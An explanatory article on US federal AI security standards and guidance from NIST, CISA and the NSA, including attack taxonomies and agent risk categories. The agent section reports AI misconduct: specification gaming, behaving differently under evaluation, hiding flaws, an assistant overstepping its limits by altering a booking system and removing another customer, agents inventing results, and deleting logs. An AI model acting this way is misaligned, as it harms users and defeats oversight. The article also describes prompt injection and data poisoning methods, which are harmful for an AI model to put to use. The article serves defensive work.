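# United States government standards and guidance for securing and testing AI systems

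## Who publishes federal guidance on AI security and testing, and what force does it have?

Several United States government bodies publish documents on testing and securing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department that does not regulate companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House also publish such documents. They include testing standards, which cover how to measure what a system can do and how it fails, and operational guidance, which covers how to protect a running system and handle incidents. Nearly all of this material is voluntary for private firms. Federal agencies often have to follow it, usually because a separate statute, presidential order or memorandum from the Office of Management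 and Budget requires them to.

A few terms recur throughout. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, which takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. Its weights are the numbers produced by training, so anyone who copies them has the model. The system is the model plus the software, data and access rights around it. An agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, such as running code or sending messages, without a person approving every step. An evaluation is any structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave.

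### The bodies and their mandates

Two parts of NIST publish guidance on AI security and testing. The Information Technology Laboratory maintains the government's main catalogue of computer-security controls (specific safeguards, such as restricted access or logging) and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary scheme for identifying and handling the risks of AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, tests models and drafts guidance on testing. Its page on NIST's website describes it as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research.

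The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), created in 2018, is part of the Department of Homeland Security. It advises power companies, hospitals and other operators of critical infrastructure, and it can give orders to civilian federal agencies.

The NSA, an intelligence agency inside the defence department, also protects the government's most sensitive networks. It opened an AI Security Center in 2023 to work with companies on protecting AI systems from foreign adversaries, and it usually publishes its advice jointly with CISA and allied governments. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, the NSA's director designates models with advanced cyber capabilities as "covered frontier models". The defence department sets the rules for its own networks and for contractors who handle its data. Recent documents may call it the Department of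 War, a secondary name that comes from a September 2025 order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, tells agencies how to manage and buy AI. In 2024 it did this mainly through two memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18, which covered risk management, governance and acquisition, according to Government Technology. Trump ordered OMB to rewrite both in January 2025, and it issued replacements that April. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for other agencies. NIST reports that, under an agreement with GSA, CAISI helps evaluate models at the point of purchase for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to commercial AI.

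Executive Order 14409 gives Treasury a new role leading an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which coordinates the scanning, discovery and patching of software flaws. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and infrastructure operators. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the order's intended beneficiaries. The choice of Treasury is a little surprising because CISA already keeps the government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and both agencies now have an interest in any serious flaw a firm finds.

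### Kinds of document and who must follow them

The title of a document is a poor guide to its force. The table gives the position of each kind taken alone.

| Kind of document | What it contains | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Broad outcomes to aim for, with the method left open | Nobody, unless a president or OMB orders agencies to use it |
| Special publication | Detailed technical guidance from NIST, sometimes a catalogue of controls | Civilian agencies, for many of the security titles |
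| Profile | A framework's outcomes, selected and ranked for one use or sector | Nobody, unless an agency or customer adopts it |
| Control overlay | Catalogue controls, chosen and adapted for one kind of system | An agency that adopts it for that system |
| Playbook | Who does what, in what order, when an incident happens | Civilian agencies, if an order or directive makes it compulsory |
| Joint information sheet | Advice that the NSA, CISA and often allied agencies sign together | Nobody |
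| OMB memorandum | Instructions on managing, funding or buying | The federal agencies it addresses |
| Binding Operational Directive | An order from CISA to fix, report or remove something | Civilian executive agencies |
| Executive order | The president's instructions to the executive branch | Executive departments and agencies |

Most of the binding requirements in the table come from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. For civilian systems, NIST writes standards and guidelines, OMB oversees agencies' compliance, and the Department of Homeland Security issues directives through CISA. NIST's most binding publications are Federal Information Processing Standards, which agencies must follow once the Secretary of Commerce approves them. FIPS 200, issued in 2006, requires agencies to select their controls from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalogue. Banks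 can use the same catalogue voluntarily.

This arrangement does not cover "national security systems", the networks that carry classified or military information. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, sets policy for them, and the NSA has the leading technical role. CISA's directives do not apply to those systems or to the Department of War's. Executive Order 14409 makes the same division. Its White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), separates national security systems, Department of War systems and civilian systems, and the Congressional Research Service lists separate tasks for the first two groups, both due by 2 July 2026.

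Executive orders are numbered, appear in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette) and cite their legal authority, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains. A president can instruct an agency directly but needs a statute to impose a duty on a private company. In 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. The next president can revoke an order on the first day in office.

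NIST documents bind private developers mainly when a contract, regulation or condition of purchase requires compliance.

### How a NIST draft becomes final

NIST often begins with a concept note describing the document it plans to write, as it has for a profile of the AI Risk Management Framework on critical infrastructure. It then publishes an initial public draft, and anyone may comment by a set date. CAISI's draft on measuring uplift (how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it), SP 2400-801, is at this stage, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027. After the comment period, staff revise the text in response to the comments. If the changes are large, they issue a second public draft, as CAISI's predecessor did in January 2025 with its guidelines on the misuse of powerful models. NIST publishes the final version when it considers the text settled. A Federal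 Information Processing Standard also needs the Secretary of Commerce's approval.

There is no general deadline for finalizing or withdrawing a draft, and some remain drafts for years. A draft is not binding, but it may still matter in practice because companies tend to build to a text they expect to become final, and buyers are free to ask for conformity with a draft. Anyone citing a draft should give its version and date, because controls and definitions can change between versions.

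CAISI also publishes reports on individual models, such as its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. These reports present findings and contain nothing for a company to comply with, although a buyer may well act on them.

### Three tasks called "security"

Officials use the word "security" for three jobs that need different skills and different documents.

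Protecting AI systems means stopping an attacker from stealing a model's weights, corrupting its training data or hiding instructions in a web page that an agent will read. Defending with AI means using a model for ordinary security work, such as finding flaws in old software or spotting an intruder on a network. Treasury's clearinghouse, with its scanning and patching, fits mostly in this category. Defending against attackers who use AI means preparing for faster and more frequent attacks, often on systems that contain no AI, such as those of a water utility that has never bought a model. The Justice Department also has a role here, because Executive Order 14409 requires it to prioritize prosecuting cybercrime committed with AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

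The jobs overlap in practice. A hospital that installs an AI scanner to find flaws in its software is using AI for defense, but it must also protect the scanner, which now has access to its network. The policy statement of Executive Order 14409 also combines the jobs. In one sentence, Trump commits the government to hardening public and private systems against outside threats, protecting American intellectual property from theft and cultivating AI capabilities (Federal Register, 2026).

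Each job needs a different kind of test. Measuring how well a model can break into computers helps defenders anticipate what attackers may soon be able to do, but it is almost no help in predicting whether the same model will obey a malicious instruction buried in an email. Testing for that requires red-teaming the whole system with its tools attached.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Within days, his administration announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The institute was small. According to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, its initial budget was $10 million, though its consortium had grown to more than 280 organisations by December 2024. The institute's mission was the safety of advanced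 AI, broadly defined. It wrote guidelines, tested models before release with its British counterpart, and helped found an international network of similar institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

Trump rescinded Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025. This ended the reporting duty on developers and removed the presidential programme that the institute had been serving. It did not close the institute, which the Commerce Department had set up itself, or change its mission. It also left NIST's older mandate in place. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 had added a section to the part of the US Code that governs NIST, according to the notes in Counsel Stack. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from that section, so it did not depend on Biden's order.

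In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the institute's mission and re-established it as CAISI, dropping "Safety" from the name. He presented the change as a break with regulation that had used national security as a pretext. He narrowed the testing work to what the department called demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told CAISI to assess rival countries' AI systems, look for backdoors and foreign influence in them, and resist foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome to American companies. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the attention to security and model evaluation but said that lawmakers now had to give the centre enough resources and authority. Its authority is indeed limited, because its testing agreements with developers are voluntary.

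Much of the work continued under the new name. NIST lists joint exercises with the British institute from both before and after the change. The new items in its list are published assessments of Chinese models, first DeepSeek's and then Z.ai's.

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of about ninety recommended policy actions. Agencies carry these out under powers they already have, and the plan created no legal duty for anyone outside government. It expanded CAISI's agenda to include evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for national-security risks in partnership with their developers, examining Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party positions, and helping other agencies run their own evaluations. The plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity programmes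 from the AI Risk Management Framework. CISA was to revise its incident-response playbooks to take account of AI, and Homeland Security was to set up a centre for sharing information on AI threats, with CAISI's help. By 2026 CAISI had renegotiated its older testing agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and had signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

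Most recently, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September 2026. *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) gives its number as 14434. The order directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the older terms in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. webindia123's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* (2026) also quotes it as saying that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the older terms in any applicable setting. The order does not change existing regulations or contracts, and the lawyer Jennifer Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that it does not change statutes either.

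Trump defined "super intelligence" for federal use by borrowing the existing definition of AI in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes that definition, which in short covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. It does not require an intellect beyond human ability, which is what "superintelligence" normally means in the technology industry, so a spam filter may count as "super intelligence" in a federal report. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition, but Giella's article of 6 December still gave the borrowed one.

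Agencies adopted the new term at different speeds. NIST had retitled its general AI page, now *Super intelligence* (2017), by the following afternoon, while the White House home page kept "Lead the World in AI" in its menu for at least six days, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The same site noticed that the order's fact sheet retroactively applied the new term to a March 2026 policy framework but left the AI Action Plan's title unchanged. Anyone searching for federal guidance therefore has to try both terms.

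CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but its stated purpose hardly changed. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a page on the university's partners, preserves the earlier mission sentence, about harnessing and securing "the potential of commercial AI systems". NIST's current version replaces "AI" with "SI" and is otherwise the same.

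## Which NIST controls apply to an AI system?

Most of the NIST controls that apply to an AI system are the ones that apply to any other computer system. They come from Special Publication (SP) 800-53, the general catalogue that federal agencies use. A rule about access or logging works much the same for a server that runs a language model as for a payroll server. NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI, but by early December 2026 that work had produced only a concept paper and an outline. An organisation that wants a list of controls for its model today has to put one together from several documents.

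Those documents run from general to specific. The AI Risk Management Framework and the Cybersecurity Framework are the broadest. The Cyber AI Profile ranks the Cybersecurity Framework's outcomes for organisations that use AI or face attacks that use it. The control overlays specify numbered safeguards, and SP 800-218A covers model development.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published version 1.0 of this framework in January 2023. It covers much more than security, and NIST describes it as a way to manage risks to "individuals, organizations, and society". Slides by the NIST computer scientist Vassilev list "secure and resilient" as one of the framework's seven attributes of trustworthy AI, which also include safety, privacy and fairness.

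The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability. Map covers what the system is for, who depends on it and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking the risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them. The functions are divided into 72 numbered outcomes. For example, an organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems (GOVERN 1.6), evaluates and documents their security and resilience (MEASURE 2.7), and has a way to switch off a system that behaves outside its intended use, with a person responsible for doing so (MANAGE 2.4).

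MEASURE 2.7 does not specify a test method or a passing score, so one hospital could meet it with a month of red-teaming and another by sending the vendor a short questionnaire. NIST offers suggestions in a companion Playbook, and organisations may use ["as many – or as few"]​ as they like. In July 2024, NIST also published a profile for generative AI that sorts its risks into twelve groups, including information security.

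Version 1.0 is final and voluntary. In March 2026, NIST listed a revised edition among its upcoming work but gave no date. The edits that the AI Action Plan requested do not change the security outcomes, so those may well stay the same.

### The Cybersecurity Framework and its AI profile

The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, final since February 2024, covers all of an organisation's computer security and was not written with AI in mind.

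The six functions of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft from October, puts Govern at the centre because senior leaders have to supply the oversight and money for the other five. The AI Risk Management Framework also has a Govern function, but the CSF's covers only cybersecurity.

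The CSF's outcomes are somewhat more concrete. Under ID.AM-07, an organisation keeps an inventory of its data. Under PR.AA-05, it sets, enforces and reviews access permissions, and gives each user no more access than the job needs. Under DE.CM-09, it monitors its hardware, software and data for signs of trouble. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) cites these outcomes throughout, along with SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response.

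*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues at NIST and MITRE (2025), applies the CSF's outcomes to AI in three focus areas: protecting AI systems ("Secure"), defending with AI ("Defend") and defending against attackers who use it ("Thwart"). MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives a power grid that balances its loads with AI as an example of Secure. NIST's March 2026 update puts supply-chain security and model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) under Secure, automated incident response under Defend, and targeted phishing and adaptive malware under Thwart.

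NIST proposes a priority for each outcome in each area: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for foundational. Organisations can raise or lower these to suit their resources, their sector's regulations or their tolerance for risk. For example, a firm that runs no AI could skip most of the Secure area and still have a lot to do under Thwart.

NIST consulted a community of more than 6,500 people on the profile, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reported mixed reactions from security professionals, some of whom said it fell short in places. The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, which precedes the initial public draft. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026, held three online working sessions in April and May, and planned to release the next draft within the year. In November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The profile therefore has at least one more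 round of public comment to go through before it is final.

### SP 800-53 and the control overlays

SP 800-53, now in release 5.2.0, contains more than a thousand controls and enhancements (additions that strengthen a control) in twenty families. Each ID shows the family and the control's number within it. AC-06 is the sixth control in the Access Control family, and SC-07(10) is the tenth enhancement to the seventh control in the System and Communications Protection family.

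An agency applies only part of the catalogue. It first rates the harm a breach of the system would do as low, moderate or high, then takes the matching starting set of controls, called a baseline, from a companion volume, SP 800-53B. It then tailors the baseline by adding and dropping controls and filling in blanks such as how often to scan. A control overlay is a set of these tailoring choices made in advance.

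NIST proposed overlays for AI in August 2025 and renamed the project in October 2026 to fit the "super intelligence" order. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. Predictive AI here means models that forecast or classify, such as one that scores loan applications.

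The most detailed text so far is the outline of the predictive overlay that NIST issued in January 2026. It covers two scenarios, using a model to predict equipment failures from sensor data and using one to screen job applicants' résumés. NIST assumes that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, and adds only what the AI requires.

The outline works through eleven controls as examples. Three of them give a good idea of the level of detail:

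- For AC-06, least privilege, NIST suggests giving training pipelines, running models and monitoring agents their own identities, which they do not share, and limiting each to specific datasets.
- For RA-05, vulnerability scanning, it proposes a scan at deployment and another after any significant change to the model or its data pipeline.
- For SC-07(10), preventing exfiltration, it suggests testing whether an attacker can feed data to the model that later helps to draw training data out.

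Five of the eleven controls are already in the moderate baseline, so an organisation that follows NIST's assumption has them in place and only needs to extend them to the model. The other six are additions. NIST does not change the wording of any of the eleven requirements. It rewrites the explanatory discussion that goes with each control and, for RA-05, also fills in the scanning schedule. These limited changes reflect a view that the old requirements are sound and mainly need explaining.

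The schedule has slipped. NIST first aimed to publish a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target to the third quarter, ending in June 2026. The project page, updated on 20 October 2026, still offered only the concept paper and the outline. NIST plans to finish all the volumes in 2027, "pending available resources". For agents, NIST has so far published little more than a description of the use cases, although its discussion of AC-06 mentions agents as identities whose access an organisation should limit.

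### Secure model development

SP 800-218A, finalised in July 2024, is for organisations that build or adapt models. It extends the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's set of practices for writing software safely, to cover training data and weights. Its tasks fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities.

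Developers protect model weights and configuration data from unauthorised access and changes (task PS.1.3), and check data for poisoning and tampering before training or fine-tuning on it (PW.3.1). These tasks apply well beyond the large AI companies, because a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further on its own data) does part of a developer's job. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a planned mapping from SP 800-53 controls to these practices, so developers would not have to work out the overlap themselves.

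### The main attacks and the controls that limit them

Two reference works provide names for the threats. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. MITRE's ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attackers' techniques and real cases. AI 100-2 is generally better for understanding an attack, and ATLAS for describing one that a security team has just seen.

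In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. The aim may be to make the model generally worse or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. ATLAS classifies the case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as poisoning. In 2016, users sent Tay abusive messages, and within a day it was repeating them.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a model already in use so that the model misclassifies it. In a 2019 case in ATLAS, researchers appended strings from a harmless program to malicious files, and Cylance's AI-based virus scanner then classified many of them as safe.

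Prompt injection works on language models because they take in instructions and data as one stream of text. In direct injection, the user types the hostile instruction. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines the indirect form as a hostile instruction in content that an agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or a web page. The user may be innocent and never see the instruction.

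An attacker can steal a model by breaking in and copying the file of weights, or by sending many queries through the model's normal interface and training an imitation on the answers.

Models sometimes memorise parts of their training text, and attackers can extract private data from them with the right prompts. A related attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a particular person's record was in the training data, but even that could harm a clinic's patients.

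The table matches each attack to an ATLAS technique and to controls from SP 800-53. Some of these pairings come from NIST's January outline, such as AC-06 with poisoning and SC-07(10) with attacks on privacy. The others are based on what each control does. They include the whole row on prompt injection, because the generative overlay does not exist yet.

| Attack | ATLAS technique | Controls that limit it | What remains possible |
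|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | AC-06, least privilege; SR-04, provenance; SI-07, integrity checks | Bad data from a source that the organisation trusts |
| Evasion | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | SA-11(02), threat modelling; SA-15(01), quality metrics | Altered inputs that nobody thought to test |
| Prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | AC-06, least privilege; SI-10, input validation; SI-15, output filtering | Misuse of access that the system needs for its work |
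| Model theft | Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024) | SI-04(02), real-time monitoring; SC-07(10), preventing exfiltration; SC-28, protecting stored data | Slow copying through normal-looking queries |
| Extraction of private data | LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | SI-12(02), minimising personal data; SI-19(06), differential privacy | Leaks of sensitive text that the model cannot do without |

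Differential privacy, in the last row, adds statistical noise so that no single person's record has much effect on the result. The noise usually makes the result somewhat less accurate.

None of these controls is a complete defence. Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) reported NIST's warning that mitigation methods were still developing. On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft of the taxonomy's next edition, SP 2400-102, which concentrates on attacks against agents and gives them their own index. Comments close on 18 December, so the 2025 edition remains the final one for now.

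### A worked example: a bank's document assistant

Suppose a bank has fine-tuned a language model to answer employees' questions from its internal documents. A loan officer asks for a summary of a business customer's file. A PDF that the customer supplied for the file contains white text on a white background that instructs the model to find other customers' account records and include them in the summary. The risk is that this indirect prompt injection causes the model to disclose confidential data.

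The most useful CSF outcome here is PR.AA-05, which covers access permissions. It maps to control AC-06, which limits people, and processes acting for them, to the access their tasks require. Many document assistants fail to meet this control because they log in to the document store under a single account that can read everything, so anyone who can influence the assistant can reach every document. The bank can fix this by having the document store check each request against the loan officer's own permissions. The hidden instruction may still affect the model, but the store will not return records the officer isn't allowed to read.

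SP 800-53A, the companion volume on assessment, gives an assessor three methods: examining documents, interviewing staff and testing. For this control, the assessor would probably ask for:

- the access policy, and a list of every permission that the assistant's account holds
- the record of the last permission review, with the name of the person who approved it
- logs that show which documents the assistant retrieved, for whom, and which requests the store refused
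- the results of a test in which staff planted hostile instructions in sample files

In that test, the bank might plant fifty differently worded instructions and run each ten times, because a model that ignores an instruction once may follow it on the next attempt. To pass, the system should complete all 500 runs without the store releasing anything that the loan officer could not have opened directly.

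AC-06 leaves two gaps. First, the officer may have legitimate access to hundreds of files, and an injected instruction could still send their contents outside the bank, for example inside a web link. The bank needs output filtering (SI-15) and limits on outgoing traffic (SC-07(10)) to address this. The second gap, fine-tuning, is harder to close. If the bank trained the model on customer records, some of that information may now be in the weights, where document permissions have no effect. The practical remedy is to keep personal data out of the training set, which is the purpose of SI-12(02).

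SP 800-53 does not bind the bank, but the bank's supervisor will be interested in the same evidence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks. Its framework for examiners suggests that the strength of controls should depend more on the possible consequences of a failure than on technical sophistication (OCC, 2026). By this reasoning, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, so a leak from the document assistant would count as an operational or compliance failure like any other.

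### Do these controls fit software whose output varies?

A fair objection is that security controls were developed for software that does the same thing each time it gets the same input. An assessor could approve a function after testing that it worked. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and a small change to its settings or training data can alter its behaviour in cases nobody tested. When testers find a flaw, developers often can't fix it by correcting a line of code.

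*NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) reports that NIST, in its concept paper, treats the risks of AI as different from those of traditional software. NIST says organisations can still manage these risks "using methods similar to those required for any type of software" if they modify the controls, add guidance and set suitable parameters. For example, under CM-04 in the January outline, an organisation widens its review of proposed changes to include their effect on the model's behaviour, because even minor changes could matter. Under RA-05, it scans for vulnerabilities again whenever the model changes significantly.

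NIST has also moved from a single sign-off toward continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI. In June 2026, it announced a mathematical proof that supports this approach. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove.

This answer is convincing for controls outside the model. In the bank example, the document store blocks the request whatever the model writes, so variation in the model's output hardly matters. Access limits, network boundaries, logs and off switches work the same way, and they make up a large share of the catalogue.

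NIST's controls are harder to apply to an AI system when they depend on telling good text from bad. For SI-03(08), NIST suggests checking incoming data for commands much as existing tools detect SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in the input to a web form. SQL has a formal grammar, so a program can reliably separate commands from data, but English has no such boundary, and a sentence that is harmless in one document may be an attack in another. The comparison is reasonable for the sensor readings in NIST's predictive scenario but would not work for a language model. NIST's list of candidate controls also includes SI-10(03), which requires a system to respond predictably to invalid input, and it is hard to say what would count as invalid input for a chatbot.

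NIST seems to know this is unsettled. It asked the public about possible gaps in existing cybersecurity approaches for agents and had received about 400 submissions by March 2026. Yet it plans to release the overlay for agents last, even though agents' output varies and they can act on it.

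## What do CISA and the NSA tell organisations that run AI systems?

CISA and the NSA advise organisations to protect an AI system much as they would any other computer system, and to be especially careful about the data it learns from and the actions it can take. The agencies publish most of this advice in joint documents with allied governments. The documents are voluntary for private firms and much shorter than NIST's control catalogue.

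NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) covers running an AI system that another organisation developed. The NSA wrote it for defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. Three later documents deal with narrower problems: NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) and *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), part of Australia's signals intelligence agency.

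| Subject and date | US signatories | Allied signatories | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying AI, April 2024 | NSA, CISA, FBI | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK | Defence contractors and owners of national security systems |
| AI data, May 2025 | NSA, CISA, FBI | Australia, New Zealand, UK | The same two groups, civilian federal agencies and critical infrastructure |
| Industrial systems, December 2025 | CISA, NSA, FBI | Australia, Canada, Germany, Netherlands, New Zealand, UK | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure |
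| Agents, May 2026 | CISA, NSA | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK | Government, critical infrastructure and industry, including developers of agents |

### Protecting the data

The NSA and its partners focus on three risks: data from outside suppliers, deliberately poisoned data, and drift, in which the data a running system receives gradually stops resembling its training data.

CISA and the NSA recommend ten practices. For example, an organisation should encrypt its data with AES-256, a standard cipher, and store it on devices that meet FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for encryption modules. Anyone who revises a dataset should sign the change digitally, using a method that can withstand attacks by quantum computers. The organisation should generally give an AI system's output the same classification as its input, so a summary of a confidential file is also confidential.

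The agencies are most specific about data poisoning. Some large training sets are lists of web addresses, and the content at those addresses can change after the curator has checked it. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its content. The agencies say that gaining enough control to poison a dataset this way costs about $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for the COYO-700M dataset. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot captures the change before an editor can reverse it. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

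To defend against the first method, the curator publishes a hash of each item, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The user then discards any download whose hash doesn't match. This gives no protection if the item was already bad when the curator added it. It also can't help with data that a developer collects straight from the web, because there is no checked original to compare with. The agencies advise organisations to avoid such data for now if they can't check it properly.

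Their advice on telling drift from an attack is less convincing. They suggest that slow changes in a system's performance are more likely to be drift, and abrupt ones an attack. But one of their own examples of drift, a data feed switching from miles to kilometres, would be abrupt, and an attacker could work slowly. The speed of a change is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show what caused it.

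### AI in industrial control systems

Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment, such as the pumps in a water plant or the turbines in a power station. A mistake there can injure people, so CISA and its partners are more cautious about these systems than about office systems. They say that predictive models typically work close to the machinery, for example to spot early signs of a fault, while language models typically work on the business network with exported data. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

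The risks they name include false alarms that distract operators, models that lose accuracy when a production process changes, and staff who forget how to run the plant by hand. They organise their advice under four principles, which in short are to understand AI, to ask whether the plant needs it, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and a way to fail safely. The main practical steps are:

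- Send data out of the industrial network to the AI system, without giving the system a permanent connection back in.
- Test on separate equipment before using the system in production.
- Keep a person involved wherever AI can affect the controls, and be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation.
- Require vendors to disclose any AI in their products and let the operator switch it off.

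The agencies also work through a fictional case in which a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness, and it caps the data traffic at 80% of network bandwidth. Most of these numbers measure whether the project is worth the money. The company sets no number for false alarms, which matter more for safety. It requires alarms to give operators context they can act on and false alarms to be rare, so that operators don't get worn out.

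### Five categories of risk from agents

In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the May 2026 document as the agencies' first joint guidance on securing AI agents. In the guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners divide the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

**Privilege risks** come from giving an agent too much access. In the scenario, a company gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access, which lets him alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little access tricks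 a program with a lot of access into acting for him.

**Design and configuration risks** come from how an organisation sets up the system. For example, a customer-support agent checks its permissions at start-up and then relies on the stored answer. When an attacker takes over an outside scheduling component, the agent keeps using approvals that it should have checked for each request. Weak barriers between systems then let the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

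**Behaviour risks** arise when an agent does something its developers or users did not intend. For example, an agent told to maximise uptime might turn off security updates because they require a restart. This is specification gaming, in which an agent meets the letter of a goal but defeats its purpose. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently while being evaluated, or hide flaws they find.

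A real case followed within months. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that a user in Australia had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system so it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

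**Structural risks** come from the connections between agents, tools and data. In the scenario, a small flaw makes several agents pass vague subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, others accept them as true, and one picks a malicious tool that spreads harmful instructions to the rest. A tool's description alone can create a risk, because agents tend to choose tools with more persuasive descriptions.

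**Accountability risks** make it hard to work out what went wrong. If one agent plans a payment, another retrieves the records and a third sends the money, each may keep a separate log, and investigators may not be able to tell which step caused an error. The logs can also be very long and repetitive.

These categories overlap considerably. In the scenario for behaviour risks, an agent that installs software updates also deletes firewall logs because a malicious insider slipped that request into an ordinary instruction. The agent can do so only because it has write access across the file system. Broad access contributes to much of the damage in the first three scenarios, which helps explain why the agencies emphasise limiting it so strongly.

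### Identity, privileges, approval and gradual adoption

The agencies want every agent to have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a register of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any unlisted ones. It should also replace shared or permanent passwords with credentials that expire when the job ends, so that a stolen credential is useful only briefly and only for one agent's work.

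An agent's privileges should cover only its current task, and the system should check them at every request. For especially powerful actions, the agent should get a credential only when it needs one. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions or edit the logs. If an agent passes authority to another agent, the grant should have an expiry time and leave a record.

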